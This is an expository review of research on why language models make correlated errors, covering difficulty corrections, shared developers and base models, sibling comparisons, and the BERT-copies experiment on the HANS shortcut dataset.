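### Correcting for difficulty

Models can also get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 82 per cent of a hard tenth of the questions wrong and 2 per cent of the rest, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each model gets 10 per cent wrong overall, but the share that both get wrong is 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8 per cent. The correlation between their errors is 0.64, although neither model has inherited anything from the other.

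Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated how much difficulty matters in practice. They used a model from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly success depends on ability, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Excess correlation is whatever remains after subtracting these predictions. On two large collections of model answers, allowing difficulty to vary greatly reduced the excess correlation, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

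But correcting for question difficulty can also hide shared blind spots. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation among them rose as the team added models from other developers. Any study of models that share a base should therefore estimate difficulty from a varied set of unrelated models.

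*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) took roughly this approach with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Pairs still chose the same wrong answer more often than those estimates predicted. The excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least similar, out of a maximum of 1. Apparently only three of the 703 pairs were descended from the same base, so the study can't show how much a common base adds.

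### How often unrelated models fail together

Models from different companies often make strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster err in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

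Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged pairs of answers. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation averaged 0.07 for pairs of one frontier model and one smaller open model. Similar ability therefore seems to matter a great deal, so a fair comparison for two models from the same base is a pair of unrelated models that are about as accurate.

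Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of the correlation between accurate models' errors. Suppose two models each appear to err on 8 per cent of questions, but the key is wrong for half of these. If the models' real errors are independent, the measured correlation is still about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to a tenth of the labels at random hardly affected the result for their ten open judges. But those judges were only about 63 per cent accurate, so label errors would make up a much smaller share of their apparent mistakes.

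Unrelated models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

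### Shared developers, architectures and families

The largest study of what makes models' errors similar is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. This avoids counting shared successes, but it doesn't measure how often both models fail, so two models that rarely fail together could still give the same wrong answer whenever they do.

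Across 349 mostly open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42 per cent, when random choices would have given 13 per cent. Across 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, it was 60 per cent against a random rate of 33 per cent. Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much different factors raised this agreement, in percentage points:

| Factor | Hugging Face | HELM |
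|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The last row adds the separate effects of each model's accuracy to their combined effect. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. In a third test, where 20 models rated job applicants, a shared developer had an effect of 0.021 on a correlation scale, which was not clearly different from zero.

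These estimates don't isolate the effect of a shared base model either, because separately pretrained models can have the same architecture, or network design, and a company may reuse training data across several base models. One pair in the study comes closer to sharing a base model. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, which Meta appears to have built on a related text model, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Yet a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. High agreement could therefore be a sign of an undisclosed common origin, but it can't establish one by itself.

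Other studies compare whole model families. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) covers mathematics and science questions, *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers questions about images, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities.

| Study | Same model, repeated answers | Same family | Different families |
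|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* | not reported | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 | not distinguishable from other models | 0.59 (all pairs of different models) |

The family effect is therefore inconsistent. Even in *LLMs as a Jury*, errors were more correlated within the Qwen family on only two of the five benchmarks, and more correlated across families on the other three. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the errors of a Gemma judge and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge were more similar than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. Models of different sizes usually have different base models, so these results are evidence about a developer's data and methods more than about inheritance from a shared base.

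The first column helps to interpret any comparison of siblings, because a model that answers the same questions twice with some randomness won't make exactly the same errors both times. The correlation between two siblings' errors could therefore be well below 1 even if they had inherited every weakness.

### Early tests of shared components

The idea that models fine-tuned from the same base make similar mistakes predates chat models. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur and colleagues compared image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with classifiers trained from random weights. The fine-tuned classifiers made similar mistakes and had similar features and weights, while those trained from scratch made different mistakes from one another.

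In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more similar outcomes. On fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably made the same individuals more likely to receive bad outcomes from every system. For systems adapted from the same pretrained model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted it.

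Kim and colleagues later simulated job markets in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model rated highest. With 20 employers choosing models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants randomly and independently, about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. The result shows that using models from different developers does little to prevent repeated rejection, although some applicants may have been poor candidates for every job.

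### Direct comparisons of siblings

Hossain and colleagues trained two Qwen judges with reinforcement learning, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If every judge erred on 35 per cent of cases, each Qwen judge would err on about 59 per cent of the cases the other got wrong, compared with 51 per cent for two different models. The difference is real but modest, and the Qwen judges' correlation is lower than the 0.56 between frontier models from three companies.

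Sibling models that inherit a preference for a particular answer letter could appear to share gaps in knowledge that they don't have. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall ability, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small Llama model. Ali then counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it with the options in every order. This left a marginal excess, linked to that Llama model and two pairs of near-duplicate models.

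The best test so far of how a shared base affects errors is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared 150 small chat models by how often each failed to refuse harmful requests. The average correlation between their failure rates was 0.984 for models with the same base, 0.811 for models whose bases came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed.

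All the models received the same fine-tuning data, so the difference between 0.984 and 0.811 is strong evidence that siblings inherit particular weaknesses from their base. These weaknesses depend much more on the individual pretraining run than on its data. When one run was repeated with the same starting weights and example order, tiny differences in computation still produced a different base model, and chat models made from the two runs had a correlation of only 0.844.

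This supports the argument about shared blind spots more directly than any comparison of companies or families, and it agrees with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that cognitive biases cluster by base model. But most unrelated models in the study still had similar failures, since even the lowest average correlation was 0.779. These correlations compare failure rates over 20 answers per request and correct for random variation, which raises them, so they aren't comparable with those in the table of families.

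The larger gaps are that the models had at most 1 billion parameters and that each pair of siblings differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples. Most real siblings come from developers who use different data. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a second set of safety data and found almost the same advantage for siblings, but both siblings in each pair were still trained on the same set. Comparing a sibling trained on the first set with one trained on the second would be a better guide to how released models behave.

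### One BERT model fine-tuned 100 times

The strongest counterexample comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. BERT is an early transformer from Google that researchers usually fine-tuned for one task at a time. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small new output layer.

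On new examples from MNLI, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. If both copies are 84 per cent accurate, that level of agreement implies a correlation of at least 0.74 between their errors. All 100 copies were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, about a third of each copy's errors. McCoy and colleagues note that some of these examples probably have incorrect labels.

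The team then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for many MNLI examples but fails when word order changes the meaning. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on five kinds of example where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

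| Kind of example | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The worst copy got all of the swapped sentences wrong, while the best got about a third wrong. The two copies shared a base model and fine-tuning data, and they scored almost the same on the usual test. A developer who checked only that score would have no reason to expect such different error rates on the swapped sentences.

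Models fine-tuned from the same base can use its representations in different ways. When copies of one base were fine-tuned on MNLI, some learned to take account of word order and others didn't, so the same base can lead to either strategy. Few MNLI examples penalise the shortcut of ignoring word order, so both strategies do well in training. Small random differences then seem to determine which one a copy learns. Siblings are therefore likely to agree where the training data settles the answer, but they can still differ on unfamiliar inputs where it doesn't.

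The passive sentences show the opposite pattern, with every copy failing on them. The copies may have inherited this weakness from BERT, but they were also all fine-tuned on the same data, which may have encouraged the shortcut especially strongly in passive sentences. Fine-tuning the same BERT on another dataset, and a separately pretrained BERT on MNLI, would help distinguish these explanations.

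Later work linked the copies' behaviour to their weights. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that image models fine-tuned from one pretrained model share a basin, meaning that a model with weights partway between theirs also performs well. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja and colleagues tested whether this holds for language tasks. They found that one pretrained model can lead to a small set of basins, and that models in the same basin tend to generalise similarly. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 BERT copies by basin gives essentially the same split as grouping them by their success on the HANS examples.

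### Whether the result holds for current models

Researchers have confirmed that random seeds can affect fine-tuned models, but mostly by comparing overall scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After removing the variation due to the limited number of test questions, it was 0.21 for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Some apparent differences between models fine-tuned from the same base are therefore noise from a small test.

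*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for five seeds on a range of language tasks. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 3.6 points (a variance of 12.83). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports retraining an adapter with only the seed changed. Scores varied between runs by about twice the usual sampling error for a 1,000-question test.

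None of these follow-ups repeats the full BERT experiment on a current chat model, which would require many copies that score alike on familiar questions and a separate test designed to expose their shortcuts. The closest is the work by Chang and colleagues, whose results suggest the opposite of the BERT finding. Their models that differed only in fine-tuning seed failed on nearly the same requests. They also cite earlier research on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on tasks than changing the pretraining seed did.

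One plausible reason for the difference is that each BERT copy had a new, randomly initialised output layer, while a chat model normally keeps the output layer of its base. Chat training also uses much more varied examples than MNLI, which may rule out more shortcuts. However, Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning data included many examples of harmful requests, so their test was closer to the models' training than HANS was to MNLI. The sibling models they tested could still diverge on problems that the fine-tuning data barely covers.
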